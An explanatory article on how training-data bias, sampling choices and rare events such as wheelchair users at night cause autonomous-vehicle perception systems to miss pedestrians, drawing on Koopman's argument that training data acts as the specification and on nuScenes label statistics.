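# Training-data bias and rare events in the perception systems of autonomous vehicles

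## How a self-driving car learns to recognize people

A self-driving car detects people with perception software, which turns signals from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar into a list of nearby objects. To train this software, engineers record traffic and have people mark the pedestrians in the recordings. A neural network then adjusts itself until its output agrees with the marks, without engineers writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. What the network can recognize therefore depends on who and what appears in the recordings. Training-data bias occurs when the recordings differ systematically from the conditions the car will meet, or contain a misleading pattern. A rare event is an object, behavior or combination of conditions that occurs infrequently per mile driven. Either problem can leave a car unable to recognize someone in front of it.

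A driverless car has to recognize a person in a wheelchair crossing a city street at night, but real fleets may rarely record pedestrians who use mobility aids. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) therefore built a simulator that includes them.

### From sensor frame to brakes

The car's sensors deliver, say, ten frames a second. Each frame contains the camera images, lidar points and radar returns from one moment. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the head of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each sensor adds. Lidar measures precise geometry. Cameras capture meaning, such as the text on a sign or the color of a traffic light. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. On a dark street, the camera image of the wheelchair user may be little more than a smudge. Darkness affects lidar less because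 it emits its own light, but it returns only a sparse cloud of points.

A trained model called a detector then draws a box around each object it finds in the frame and attaches a name and a confidence score. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) found that lidar detectors place objects precisely but often misname small ones, while camera detectors name objects well but misjudge their distance. Even people struggle to pick out a stroller in a lidar point cloud. The detector may draw no box around the wheelchair user, draw one only once the car has come closer, or give the box the wrong name.

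The tracker then links boxes from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed. If the detector misses the person in every frame, the tracker has nothing to link, and the rest of the software treats the lane as empty. Intermittent boxes also cause problems. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by four engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, describes detections that come and go over a short video although the scene barely changes. Trackers commonly wait for a few matching boxes before they accept a new object, to avoid tracking false detections. At ten frames a second, waiting three frames takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 meters. If the detector's label switches between "bicycle" and "pedestrian", some trackers will start a new object and discard the earlier speed estimate.

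Prediction software then estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that this requires accounting for social conventions as well as physics. If the system starts tracking an object late, the software has little history to work from and estimates its speed poorly. Mislabeling an object can also lead the software to predict the wrong kind of motion. For example, if the system labels a cyclist as a trash can, the software may expect the cyclist to stay still, when the cyclist will probably continue along the lane. Most models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road were trained on daytime footage. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, assembled night-time dashcam clips from six cities because the lack of such data left the models' performance after dark largely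 unknown.

Last, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and it does not brake for a person the car never detects. Firm braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 meters per second every second, so from 50 km/h it needs roughly 14 meters to stop. A car that starts to brake 25 meters from the wheelchair user stops with 11 meters to spare. If it starts one second later, it travels about 14 meters before braking and hits the person at about 22 km/h.

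Misclassifying a person usually does less harm than failing to detect them. The car will brake for almost any solid object in its path, so Ma and colleagues give a detector partial credit for classifying a child as an adult but none for missing the child. Correct classification matters most before the person enters the lane, when the car still has to predict whether the object at the curb is about to move.

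### Training and testing

Until about 2012, engineers hand-coded many of the visual features that a recognition program looked for, such as edges and outlines. In deep learning, which replaced this approach, the network derives its own features from data. The drawback is that nobody writes down what counts as a pedestrian. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues from this that the training data acts as the specification.

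The procedure, known as supervised training, begins with the recordings. Annotators draw a box around every person in the selected frames and label it "pedestrian". The developers set some of these frames aside and use the rest, the training set, to adjust the network. For each frame the network produces its own boxes and scores, and a formula called the loss turns the disagreement with the annotators into a number. For the name of an object, a common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score that the network gave to the correct name. A pedestrian who scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.3. Errors in the position of the box add further terms. An optimization program then changes the network's parameters, often many millions of them, by small steps in whichever direction lowers the average loss:

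average loss = (1/*N*) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *N*)

It repeats this over the whole training set many times. In its plain form, this average gives every example the same weight, so rare kinds of examples have little effect on it.

A network can reduce its loss partly by memorizing its training frames, so developers measure it on frames it has never trained on. They use a validation set during development, to choose between versions and tune settings, and a test set for the final measurement. Two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the score will overstate how well the network handles new scenes. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, guards against this by assigning each city to only one set. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that repeated testing on the same set leaks information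 about it to the developers, and they recommend a hold-out set that the developers never receive.

Even a clean test score applies only to conditions like those in the test set. In a drone-racing example from the National Academies, a system that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human pilots won easily after a small change to the track.

### Misses and false alarms

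To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the annotators'. A box counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real object; Ma and colleagues use several limits for the distance between the two centers, ranging from half a meter to 4 meters. The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report, and recall is one minus the miss rate. A false alarm is a report of a pedestrian where there is none. Precision is the share of reports that are correct.

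All of these depend on the detection threshold, the confidence score below which the software discards a box. The following invented figures are for a test set with 1,000 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | Miss rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 980 | 20 | 2% | 600 | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 30 more people and produces 500 more false alarms. Some of those false alarms would make the car brake hard for a shadow, perhaps with another driver close behind, so developers cannot set the threshold near zero. Suppose the wheelchair user scores 0.4 because the network has trained on few wheelchair users. The car reacts if the threshold is 0.3, but at 0.5 the software discards the detection. The usual scoring method spreads confidence over a fixed list of categories,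 and Abrecht and colleagues stress that the street contains things that are not on any list, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that a person is there.

Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible threshold, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Researchers usually compute it for each class of object and then average the results.

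### What a good average can hide

Suppose a test set contains 1,000,000 labeled pedestrians, of whom 500 use wheelchairs. One detector finds 950,000 people, including all 500 wheelchair users, for a recall of 95%. A second detector finds the same people except for the wheelchair users, all of whom it misses. Its recall is 94.95%, only 0.05 percentage points lower, a difference many developers would not notice between two versions of a model. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would include about five wheelchair users, and the same difference would be indistinguishable from chance variation, which typically moves a recall of 95% by about 0.2 points in a set that size.

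The remedy is to compute recall separately for wheelchair users, which requires labels that identify them. Many data sets lack this detail. KITTI and Waymo's public data set, two standard collections, label only three common classes of object. The nuScenes data set, also widely used, has separate labels for children, police officers and construction workers, but its standard benchmark merges them with adults into one "pedestrian" class. Because adults far outnumber the others, the score for that class is close to a score for adults alone.

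Ma and colleagues tested detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes without merging them. CCF, a camera-and-lidar detector from 2026, reached a mean average precision of 79.8 on the classes with more than 50,000 labeled examples and 9.2 on those with fewer than 5,000. Average precision also falls when a detector mislabels objects or reports ones that aren't there, so the 9.2 does not mean that CCF misses nine in ten rare objects. In one experiment, the researchers combined a lidar detector with the annotators' own camera boxes instead of a camera detector's output. The score on rare classes rose to 73.6, compared with 29.2 for their best real system. The lidar detector had evidently already located many of the rare objects, and much of the shortfall came from classifying them incorrectly.

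The problem is harder when annotators label wheelchair users as "pedestrian", because counting the examples in each class then doesn't show that wheelchair users are rare. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) documents the same pattern among vehicles, where detectors with high overall scores did significantly worse on unusual subsets such as very large vehicles.

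### The conditions a car must handle

A developer has to prepare a car only for its operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which the car is designed to drive itself. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the streets of one city, day and night, except in snow. The wheelchair user at night falls inside that ODD, so the company cannot dismiss the encounter as out of scope. But an ODD is a coarse description. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every property of the world that might matter to a detector, down to the texture of clothing and the angle of a street lamp.

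Within the ODD, how often something appears on the road can differ from how often it appears in the training set. Koopman uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in or missing from the training data, however common it is in the world. Developers had not foreseen electric scooters, for example, and many data sets contained none, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian, and a predictor might then expect walking pace. The rider is an edge case even in a city full of scooters. A police officer directing traffic around a crash is a rare sight, but stops being an edge case once a company has recorded and labeled enough examples.

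### Systems of 2025 and 2026

The classical design runs a detector, tracker, predictor and planner in sequence, while newer systems merge these steps. An end-to-end model is a network, or several connected ones, that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Many companies also use vision-language models, trained on large collections of images and text, to interpret unusual scenes.

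Waymo combines the approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast network that fuses the sensor signals and still outputs objects, alongside a slower vision-language model. A third network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate layer checks that path. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. Such general knowledge might well help with a wheelchair too. But the vision-language model does not replace the detector, because Waymo (2026) found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space on their own.

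All these designs still learn from recorded driving. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of recordings, probably selected from more than a million. The Swedish trucking company Einride plans to adapt Alpamayo with recordings from its own freight runs, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, describes end-to-end models as brittle in dangerous situations with few training examples. The researchers trained their model to reason in words before it acts, and its planning accuracy on hard cases improved by up to 12%, though most of the difficulty remains.

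Merging the steps can also make a gap harder to find. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's engineers can check the sensor-fusion network's object list against what was on the street. A network that turns pixels straight into steering may not produce such a list, in which case testers have to infer from the way the car drives that it missed a wheelchair user.

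## Koopman's argument that training data acts as the specification

Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that a learned detector's training set takes the place of detailed written requirements. If a car drives toward a wheelchair user without braking, either the engineers built the detector badly or they built it correctly from bad instructions. With most safety-critical software, testers could find out which by reading the requirements, but a learned detector has no written requirements at the level of detail they need.

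### From written requirements to examples

The argument starts from how engineers ordinarily show that a car's software is safe. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, arranges development in a V. Down the left side, engineers write requirements for the whole vehicle, break them into specifications for each component, and then write the code. Up the right side, they test each component against its specification and finally the vehicle against the original requirements. A brake controller might have to reach full pressure within a set number of milliseconds. A tester can measure that, and an assessor can trace the number back to the hazard that made it necessary. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note the scheme's underlying assumption that engineers have completely specified each component's behavior.

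For a pedestrian detector, this chain stops partway down the V. An engineer can write "identify pedestrians" near the top, but nobody writes the rules that decide which pixels are a pedestrian. The same software would have learned to find traffic cones if the annotators had drawn boxes around those instead. In their slides for the paper, Koopman and Wagner therefore call the training data the system's "de facto requirements" and classify it as safety critical. Koopman (2018) put it more bluntly in a NASA workshop talk, listing machine learning as having "no requirements" and training data as difficult to validate.

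If the training set serves as the requirements, a gap in it is a requirements defect, which ordinary testing is bad at finding. A test can expose a number that a programmer mistyped, because the code then departs from its specification, but if the specification leaves out wheelchair users, the code can satisfy it and still fail to detect one. Salay and colleagues similarly argue that, up to the limits of the network and the learning algorithm, a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, so successful training does not count as verification. A test set drawn from the same recordings will usually have the same gap.

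### No accidental correlations, and enough rare events

The training set must therefore meet two requirements. The first is that it contain no accidental correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training set but not on the road. Koopman and Wagner list such correlations among the reasons a learned system may be brittle. *Op-Ed About Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a car that might stop for pedestrians during testing because it has learned that heads are round, and then have trouble with an unusual hat. This error is a form of overfitting, in which a network learns incidental details of its training examples, and testing reveals it only if the test set includes unusual hats.

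The second demand, for enough examples of rare events, comes from a question in the slides about what happens if developers leave out a moderately rare case. The system may then behave unexpectedly, because people's idea of "almost the same" does not reliably predict how a network will respond. As evidence, the slides show images from a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which a network no longer recognized a bus after a change so slight that the slide has to magnify it. Szegedy's team had computed those changes to fool the network. The images therefore undermine trust in human judgments of similarity, but they provide little evidence of how often a hat or a raincoat causes the same failure.

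A training set without wheelchair users can violate both demands at once. If everyone in the set is upright and on two legs, a network can detect them all by relying on legs, and the training loss won't push it to learn other features. The network will also detect every pedestrian in a test set recorded on the same streets, but on the road it may miss a wheelchair user, who is seated, with wheels where a standing person's legs would be. Engineers could describe this failure as a missing rare event, since the set had no wheelchair users, or as an accidental correlation between being a pedestrian and having visible legs. Adding wheelchair users addresses both problems, provided there are enough of them to make legs an unreliable way to detect pedestrians.

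Inferring a general rule from examples, which philosophers call induction, always carries the risk that an unseen case will contradict the rule, however many examples support it. Europeans had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors found black ones in western Australia in the 1690s. Training a perception system and judging a car by its test drives both rely on induction. A tester who has watched a detector find 100,000 people on foot may still not know whether it can find someone in a wheelchair.

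Koopman and Wagner compare thousands of uneventful test miles to white swans and advise testers to add black swans by deliberately feeding the software abnormal inputs. Their center had done this with robots and found defects that extensive field testing had missed. But most of the defects they list are conventional programming errors, such as arrays that were too small or clocks that ran backward. The method is less helpful with a kind of pedestrian that no tester has thought of.

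### What happens when the training set changes

A company that learns its detector misses wheelchair users can add examples of them and retrain it. Koopman and Wagner argue that the company must then repeat the entire validation, however small the addition. Training adjusts all the network's parameters together, so 500 new images of wheelchair users may also alter how the network responds to children or cyclists. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different solution even when the training set stays the same, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

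The op-ed turned this into a policy proposal. In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation had published a draft policy that called for a new safety assessment only after a "significant" software change. Koopman and Wagner objected that a company could avoid the assessment by numbering a major update 8.6.1 instead of 9.0. They wanted any change that might affect safety to trigger an assessment. In conventional software, designers keep this practical by putting critical and non-critical functions on separate computers, so that a new icon on the radio display cannot affect the brakes. A single neural network has no such partition. In his own comments on the policy, *Response to DoT Policy on Highly Automated Vehicles*, Koopman (2016) listed first a requirement that companies submit a safety argument covering the validation of machine learning. He also raised representative data and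 overfitting with the trade publication EE Times, which summarized his response.

Full revalidation is less work than it sounds when the tests use recordings, because a computer can rerun a fixed set of them overnight. But road miles driven by the old version are, strictly, evidence only about that version, so the new version would need to be driven again.

Rare cases make the cycle expensive. Koopman and Wagner observe that one should expect learning to fail in these cases, and that data for them costs the most. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, as in the invented test set above, a company that relies on chance encounters must record about two million pedestrians to collect 1,000 wheelchair users. It could record 1,000 adults on foot in an afternoon on a busy street. In a 2017 statement, Edge Case Research concluded that a safety claim has to argue that the system has trained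 on all potential safety-relevant situations, and that this may be impossible to justify.

### Writing requirements for the data

Koopman and Wagner argue that writing requirements for the training set instead of the detector leaves the same problem, because someone must still show that the requirements are complete. A developer could require, for example, at least 1,000 wheelchair users, half of them at night and a quarter partly hidden behind parked cars. Anyone can check whether the data meets these requirements, but a developer who never thought of wheelchair users would leave them out of the requirements too.

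Salay and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that a training set is an incomplete specification but argue that engineers can state the top-level requirement fully, trace it to hazards, write detailed data requirements beneath it, and verify the data against those. They would replace completeness with coverage, the share of a defined list of conditions that the data contains, as software testers already do when they design tests.

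*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, applies this idea. A table links each safety requirement to the data requirements that help to satisfy it, which are grouped under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One data requirement is that every training or test sample with pedestrians in it must contain exactly one. A data set that meets this requirement therefore contains no groups of people. This omission is harmless if the braking system will only ever face lone pedestrians, but on an ordinary city street it would be a serious fault that checking the data against the requirement would not reveal.

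*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls the sample data an "inductive" requirements specification and measures its quality by how much of the written, "deductive" specification it covers. This measure has the same limit, because the score does not fall when the data lacks a situation that the written specification also omits.

Koopman and Wagner are right that the problem survives when it moves from the training data to a list of conditions the data should cover, but the list still helps. Outsiders can read 200 conditions and notice that wheelchairs are missing, which they could never do with millions of frames. The harder obstacle may be that few companies know how to write such a list. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had difficulty specifying perception up front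 and relied on scenarios and operational design domains (ODDs) instead. The practitioners also struggled to specify edge cases, data and annotations. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) still described specifying training data as an open challenge. It proposes deriving data requirements from what engineers know about causes and effects, but its test case is a fault detector for the cooling of electric motors, a far more constrained setting than a street.

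### Edge cases without rarity

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. They distinguished it from a corner case, which is a combination of individually normal conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. If the car can handle that combination without special design work, the combination is not an edge case, even if it is rare. They also noted that edge cases can occur together, which undermines any calculation that treats failures as independent. On Halloween, for example, every robotaxi in a city meets strange-looking pedestrians.

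By 2026, Koopman had dropped rarity from his definition of an edge case. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines edge cases only by what the training data lacks. Heavy parkas qualify if the company recorded only in summer, and high-visibility vests qualify if its cars avoided construction zones. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2019 text already mentioned a light haze that is unremarkable to a human driver but falls into a gap in the training data. Under the new wording, though, a company can no longer answer a complaint by saying that the situation was unusual.

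The essay explains the idea with a diagram of training data as points on a plane, with one cluster for dry roads and another for wet roads. Point A lies between the clusters and might be a damp road after the rain has stopped. The network has examples on either side, but it may arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet. The remedy could be an intermediate response, or many more examples if damp roads turn out to form their own cluster. For a pedestrian detector trained on footage from noon and midnight, dusk would resemble point A. Point B lies far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road. The network has nothing to extrapolate from there, so the company needs new data. Koopman says the diagram is meant to give intuition and is not rigorous; real sensor data has far more than two dimensions, which makes it harder to judge whether a point lies between clusters.

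A company can also miss a rare event that occurs in the conditions it sampled. For example, dry roads are occasionally slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares this to studying a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that a million random tickets include a winner is about 0.3%, and a researcher who trusted the sample would conclude that the prize does not exist. Koopman's heavy-tail argument addresses how many such events there are and how much of the total risk they carry together.

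Some of the most difficult edge cases contain only objects that any good training set includes, such as pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The only visible difference may be whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A detector could label the person and the sign correctly in both scenes, and the car could still drive into the work zone. In the conference slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) distinguishes these problems of context from novel objects, such as an elephant on a city street, and from familiar objects with novel attributes, such as a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 mph. He considers contexts the hardest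 to collect exhaustively. Even 20 yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations.

### Whether a detector needs an example of everything

Neural networks generalize beyond their training data. A detector that has never seen a particular green coat will normally still detect the person wearing it. A useful detector needs this ability because no two pedestrians look exactly alike, so the demand to train on every situation cannot be met literally.

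Even if training data is not literally the specification, Koopman's argument holds as long as nobody can tell beforehand which cases missing from the data the network will get right. A written requirement such as "Stop for any person in the lane" covers wheelchair users even if its author never thought of them, whereas a set of labeled images specifies the answer only for those images. Since training can reach different solutions from the same data, two networks could agree on every training example and disagree about the wheelchair user.

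Koopman's view that training data acts as the specification is more useful for safety than treating the learned model itself as the specification, as *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) suggests. The model would settle every case, but whatever it did would be correct by definition, so a tester would have nothing to check it against. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), like Koopman, calls the training data an implicit specification. It says someone must check that data for correctness, completeness and bias, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous language for stating those properties.

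Salay and colleagues question the comparison with ordinary software on more basic grounds. "Pedestrian" may be a category that no set of rules can fully define, since people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. Partial rules can still help; a detector could reject any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall. But if the category can't be fully defined, no one could have written a complete specification for the detector. The examples are then the best specification available, which makes their quality more important.

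Theory offers some support for the demand for rare examples in particular. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) considers data in which many small groups each contribute only a few examples. A learning algorithm memorizes an example, in its sense, if the model labels that example correctly after training on it but would probably have failed without it. As a formula:

memorization = P(correct label, example included) − P(correct label, example left out)

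If a network labels a picture of a wheelchair user correctly 90% of the time when the picture is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not, the picture's memorization value is 0.7. The network did not learn to recognize this picture reliably from the other examples. The theory shows that an algorithm may have to memorize such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, because it cannot distinguish a labeling error from the only example of a real group. If the example does represent a real group, memorizing it helps with similar cases later.

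*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that the result assumes, among other things, that the small groups together make up a sizable part of the data, perhaps 5–10%. It also warns that one related proof relies on extreme cases in which groups with a single example dominate. The theory concerns labels, but a car most needs to know that something is in its path. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, lidar detectors located many rare objects but misnamed them. Koopman told The New York Times, in a remark reprinted by Carnegie Mellon University, that the technology is "really bad at things it has never seen before". That is a fair summary of how it names objects, but probably too strong a claim about how it detects solid obstacles.

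Koopman has also softened his own demand that training data cover every safety-relevant situation. In 2026 he asks instead whether companies can catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk. He thinks they are easily a decade away from that, if they can get there at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants.

### Whether every mistake is an edge case

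In the 2026 essay, Koopman also goes further than his definition, claiming that unless equipment has failed, a vehicle that makes a mistake has "by definition" met an edge case, something on which it was under-trained. On this reading, the statement that edge cases cause failures can never be false, and it does not help a developer find the next edge case. In a footnote, Koopman anticipates objections but attributes them to doubts about whether better training is possible.

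The claim has some merit as a rule about responsibility. Requirements engineers reason the same way. If software does exactly what its specification demands and someone gets hurt, the specification was wrong, and the company that wrote it has to fix it. It is a poor diagnosis, though, because it groups together causes that need different fixes. Even with thousands of good training examples, a network may be too small to tell two similar shapes apart, or a distant person may return too few lidar points for any detector to recognize.

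Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He concedes that retraining on an edge case may not work, and he speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to correct. If extra examples do not fix an error, a shortage of examples cannot be its only cause.

Using "edge case" in the narrower sense of a gap in the training data avoids the circularity. A developer can then count the wheelchair users in a training set before anyone is hurt, predict that the detector will miss them more often than other pedestrians, and check the prediction with a separate test.

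## How data collection leaves out people and dangerous situations

Annotators gave wheelchairs a separate label in nuScenes, so a developer can count the wheelchair users in the dataset. They drew 503 boxes with that label and 208,240 around adults, according to the project's table, which the data card *NuScenes Dataset* reproduces. Part of this gap exists because most people on the street walk. Abrecht and colleagues note that any recording will reflect such an imbalance, and they count it as a data bias even if the recording is faithful. Developers add other biases, deliberately or not, starting with their choice of where to record. More driving on the same streets would add wheelchair users in proportion, but it would not add people whom the collection procedure filters out.

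### Streets, seasons and hours

The robotaxi company nuTonomy, later Motional, recorded the nuScenes dataset with two small electric cars in Boston and Singapore. The company chose varied routes through residential and industrial areas and drove by day and night, in sun, cloud and rain (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Night accounts for 11.6% of the labeled frames and rain for 19.4%.

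Any plan for collecting driving data produces some sampling bias, meaning that certain people or situations appear less often in the recordings than the car will later encounter them. For example, a company that records business districts on weekday mornings will film few children, because they are at school.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and driving, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. With *x* for a sensor frame and *y* for its correct labels:

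P_training(*x*) ≠ P_road(*x*), but P(*y* | *x*) is unchanged

A network trained only on images taken in sun, cloud and rain has had no examples of a pedestrian in a white coat in front of a snowbank. Abrecht and colleagues add that a shift from the training data can also arise in the signal. If a company fits a new camera model or changes its image processing, the network's input changes even though the street stays the same. Aging sensors and changes in clothing fashion can also alter the input.

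Older data sets cover a narrower range of driving conditions. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) compares six data sets, the three oldest of which were recorded only on dry days. One of these three, KITTI, was recorded in and around a single German city.

The published 19.4% share for rain in nuScenes probably overstates how much of the data shows people in a downpour, because a scene counts as rainy if there are drops on the windshield, whether or not rain is still falling.

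### What a careful driver prevents

Expert drivers manually drove the cars that collected the nuScenes data, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). A good driver who notices a restless child at the curb slows down early and prevents a dangerous encounter, so the recording shows only a slow car and a child on the sidewalk.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *The Human Filter Pitfall for Autonomous System Safety* that data from human-driven vehicles has gaps wherever people know how to avoid danger. In their hypothetical example, an automatic emergency brake works poorly when an obstacle lies in a tight curve. If drivers habitually slow down for such curves, the problem may not appear in the data, but an automated car that takes the curve faster will be exposed to it.

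When the drivers who record training data slow down for pedestrians, the recordings show a longer approach than an automated car would have if it kept its speed. A driver who has slowed to 20 km/h takes 4.5 seconds to close from 40 meters to 15, and a camera running at ten frames a second records 45 frames. An automated car that holds 50 km/h records 18. Individual images look much the same at either speed, so the difference probably does less harm to a detector than to the prediction software. Pedestrians also respond to the car's speed, and someone who steps out in front of a slowing car might have waited for a fast one. Software trained on considerate driving therefore has few examples of what people do when the car doesn't slow down.

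Koopman, Kane and Black warn that people and automated systems may find different situations difficult, so crash records may not fill the gap in the data. An automated car might perfectly handle the situations in which people typically crash and still fail in one that people manage safely every day.

### Which recordings survive

The five and a half hours of nuScenes take up about 450 gigabytes. At that rate, 100 cars driving ten hours a day would produce some 80 terabytes daily, so a fleet operator has to choose what to save. It might program the cars to save the seconds around hard braking, a takeover by the safety driver, or an uncertain detection. But if the driver slows gently for a wheelchair user while the detector classifies the lane as empty with high confidence, none of these triggers fires, and the company loses a recording of an error it needs to find.

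Motional's nuImages is a companion set of 93,000 labeled images. Fong and colleagues say the team selected about 75% of them partly by how uncertain an image detector was, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and night. The team sampled the other 25% uniformly to avoid strong biases. That quarter can include images where the detector was confident but missed an object, though only about as often as such misses occur in ordinary driving.

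The nuScenes dataset consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, picked by hand from about 15 hours of driving. The selection favored busy intersections, construction sites, ambulances and jaywalkers. This makes rare events more common in the dataset than on the road, which is good for training but means that nuScenes can't be used to estimate how often people jaywalk.

Quality and privacy checks also remove data. The nuScenes team discarded a whole scene if it could not align the camera and lidar data well enough. It also discarded some nuImages pictures that were too dark or too light, although a car on an unlit road has to act on whatever its camera records. The team then reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and removed about 50 to protect people's privacy. These were a tiny share of the 93,000 images, but they all showed people at close range, where a detector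 has the least time to recover from a miss.

### What the labels leave out

The nuScenes annotators labeled objects in 23 classes. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that, for the detection benchmark, the researchers merged children and some other groups with adults and dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 boxes. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices (including electric scooters) became "void", so the benchmark does not score them.

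Leaving wheelchair users out of the labels is worse for them than merging their class with another. If a developer trains a detector on only the ten benchmark classes, the training set has no boxes for wheelchair users. Unless the developer masks out the area where a wheelchair user appears, the loss treats it as background and penalizes the network for detecting a person there. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the labels and what was on the street, and here it would train the network to miss wheelchair users.

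Other rules remove people who are far away or partly hidden. The nuScenes team deleted any box that contained no lidar or radar points, since the object was probably distant or hidden. For one camera-based detector in the supplement, the team also left out training objects that were less than 40% visible. A child whose head shows above the hood of a parked car could fall below that limit, and some of the most dangerous crossings begin with that view. The rule still has a sensible purpose, because a box that contains mostly car hood is a poor example of a pedestrian.

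Darkness makes labeling harder too. The supplement reports that mean average precision on night scenes was 36% lower than on the full validation set for a lidar detector, and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. The researchers note that night scenes contain few objects and that annotators struggle with poor visibility, so some of the drop may come from the labels. Abrecht and colleagues also note that label errors in general can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

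Annotators also disagree about who is a child. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five annotators label several thousand of the same people, and their average agreement on age was 94.7%. That sounds high, but almost everyone in the pictures is an adult, so annotators who assigned the same mix of labels at random would agree 90.9% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.947 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) ≈ 0.42

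A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The instructions allowed "kid" only for people who were clearly recognizable as children and visibly smaller, so a tall 12-year-old would probably count as an adult.

The six data sets contain about 507,000 labeled people, but only 108,000 (21%) fill more than 6,000 pixels, the size the researchers needed to judge age and other attributes. Of the roughly 90,000 people whose attributes they labeled, about 1% were children, and less than 1% used wheelchairs or personal mobility devices. The true share of children may be higher, because a child falls below 6,000 pixels at a shorter distance from the camera than an adult does.

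### Many labels, few people

The nuScenes annotators labeled two frames per second, so someone who stays in view for a whole 20-second scene receives 40 boxes, all showing the same clothes and often much the same background. The last column below is the number of boxes divided by 40, rounded up. This is the smallest number of appearances that could account for the boxes, where an appearance is one person or object in one scene.

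| Label | Boxes | Share of these boxes | Fewest possible appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 93.7% | 5,206 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 4.1% | 230 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.9% | 52 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.5% | 27 |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.3% | 19 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.2% | 13 |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 0.2% | 10 |

The real numbers are higher, because many people leave the picture sooner. If each wheelchair stayed in view for five seconds, the 503 boxes would come from about 50 appearances, and a network would still have only that many examples to learn from, each in ten slightly different versions. The project's table covers 1.17 million boxes of all classes, fewer than the 1.4 million that Caesar and colleagues report for the whole data set, presumably because it leaves out the test labels, which are not public.

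### The same places in training and testing

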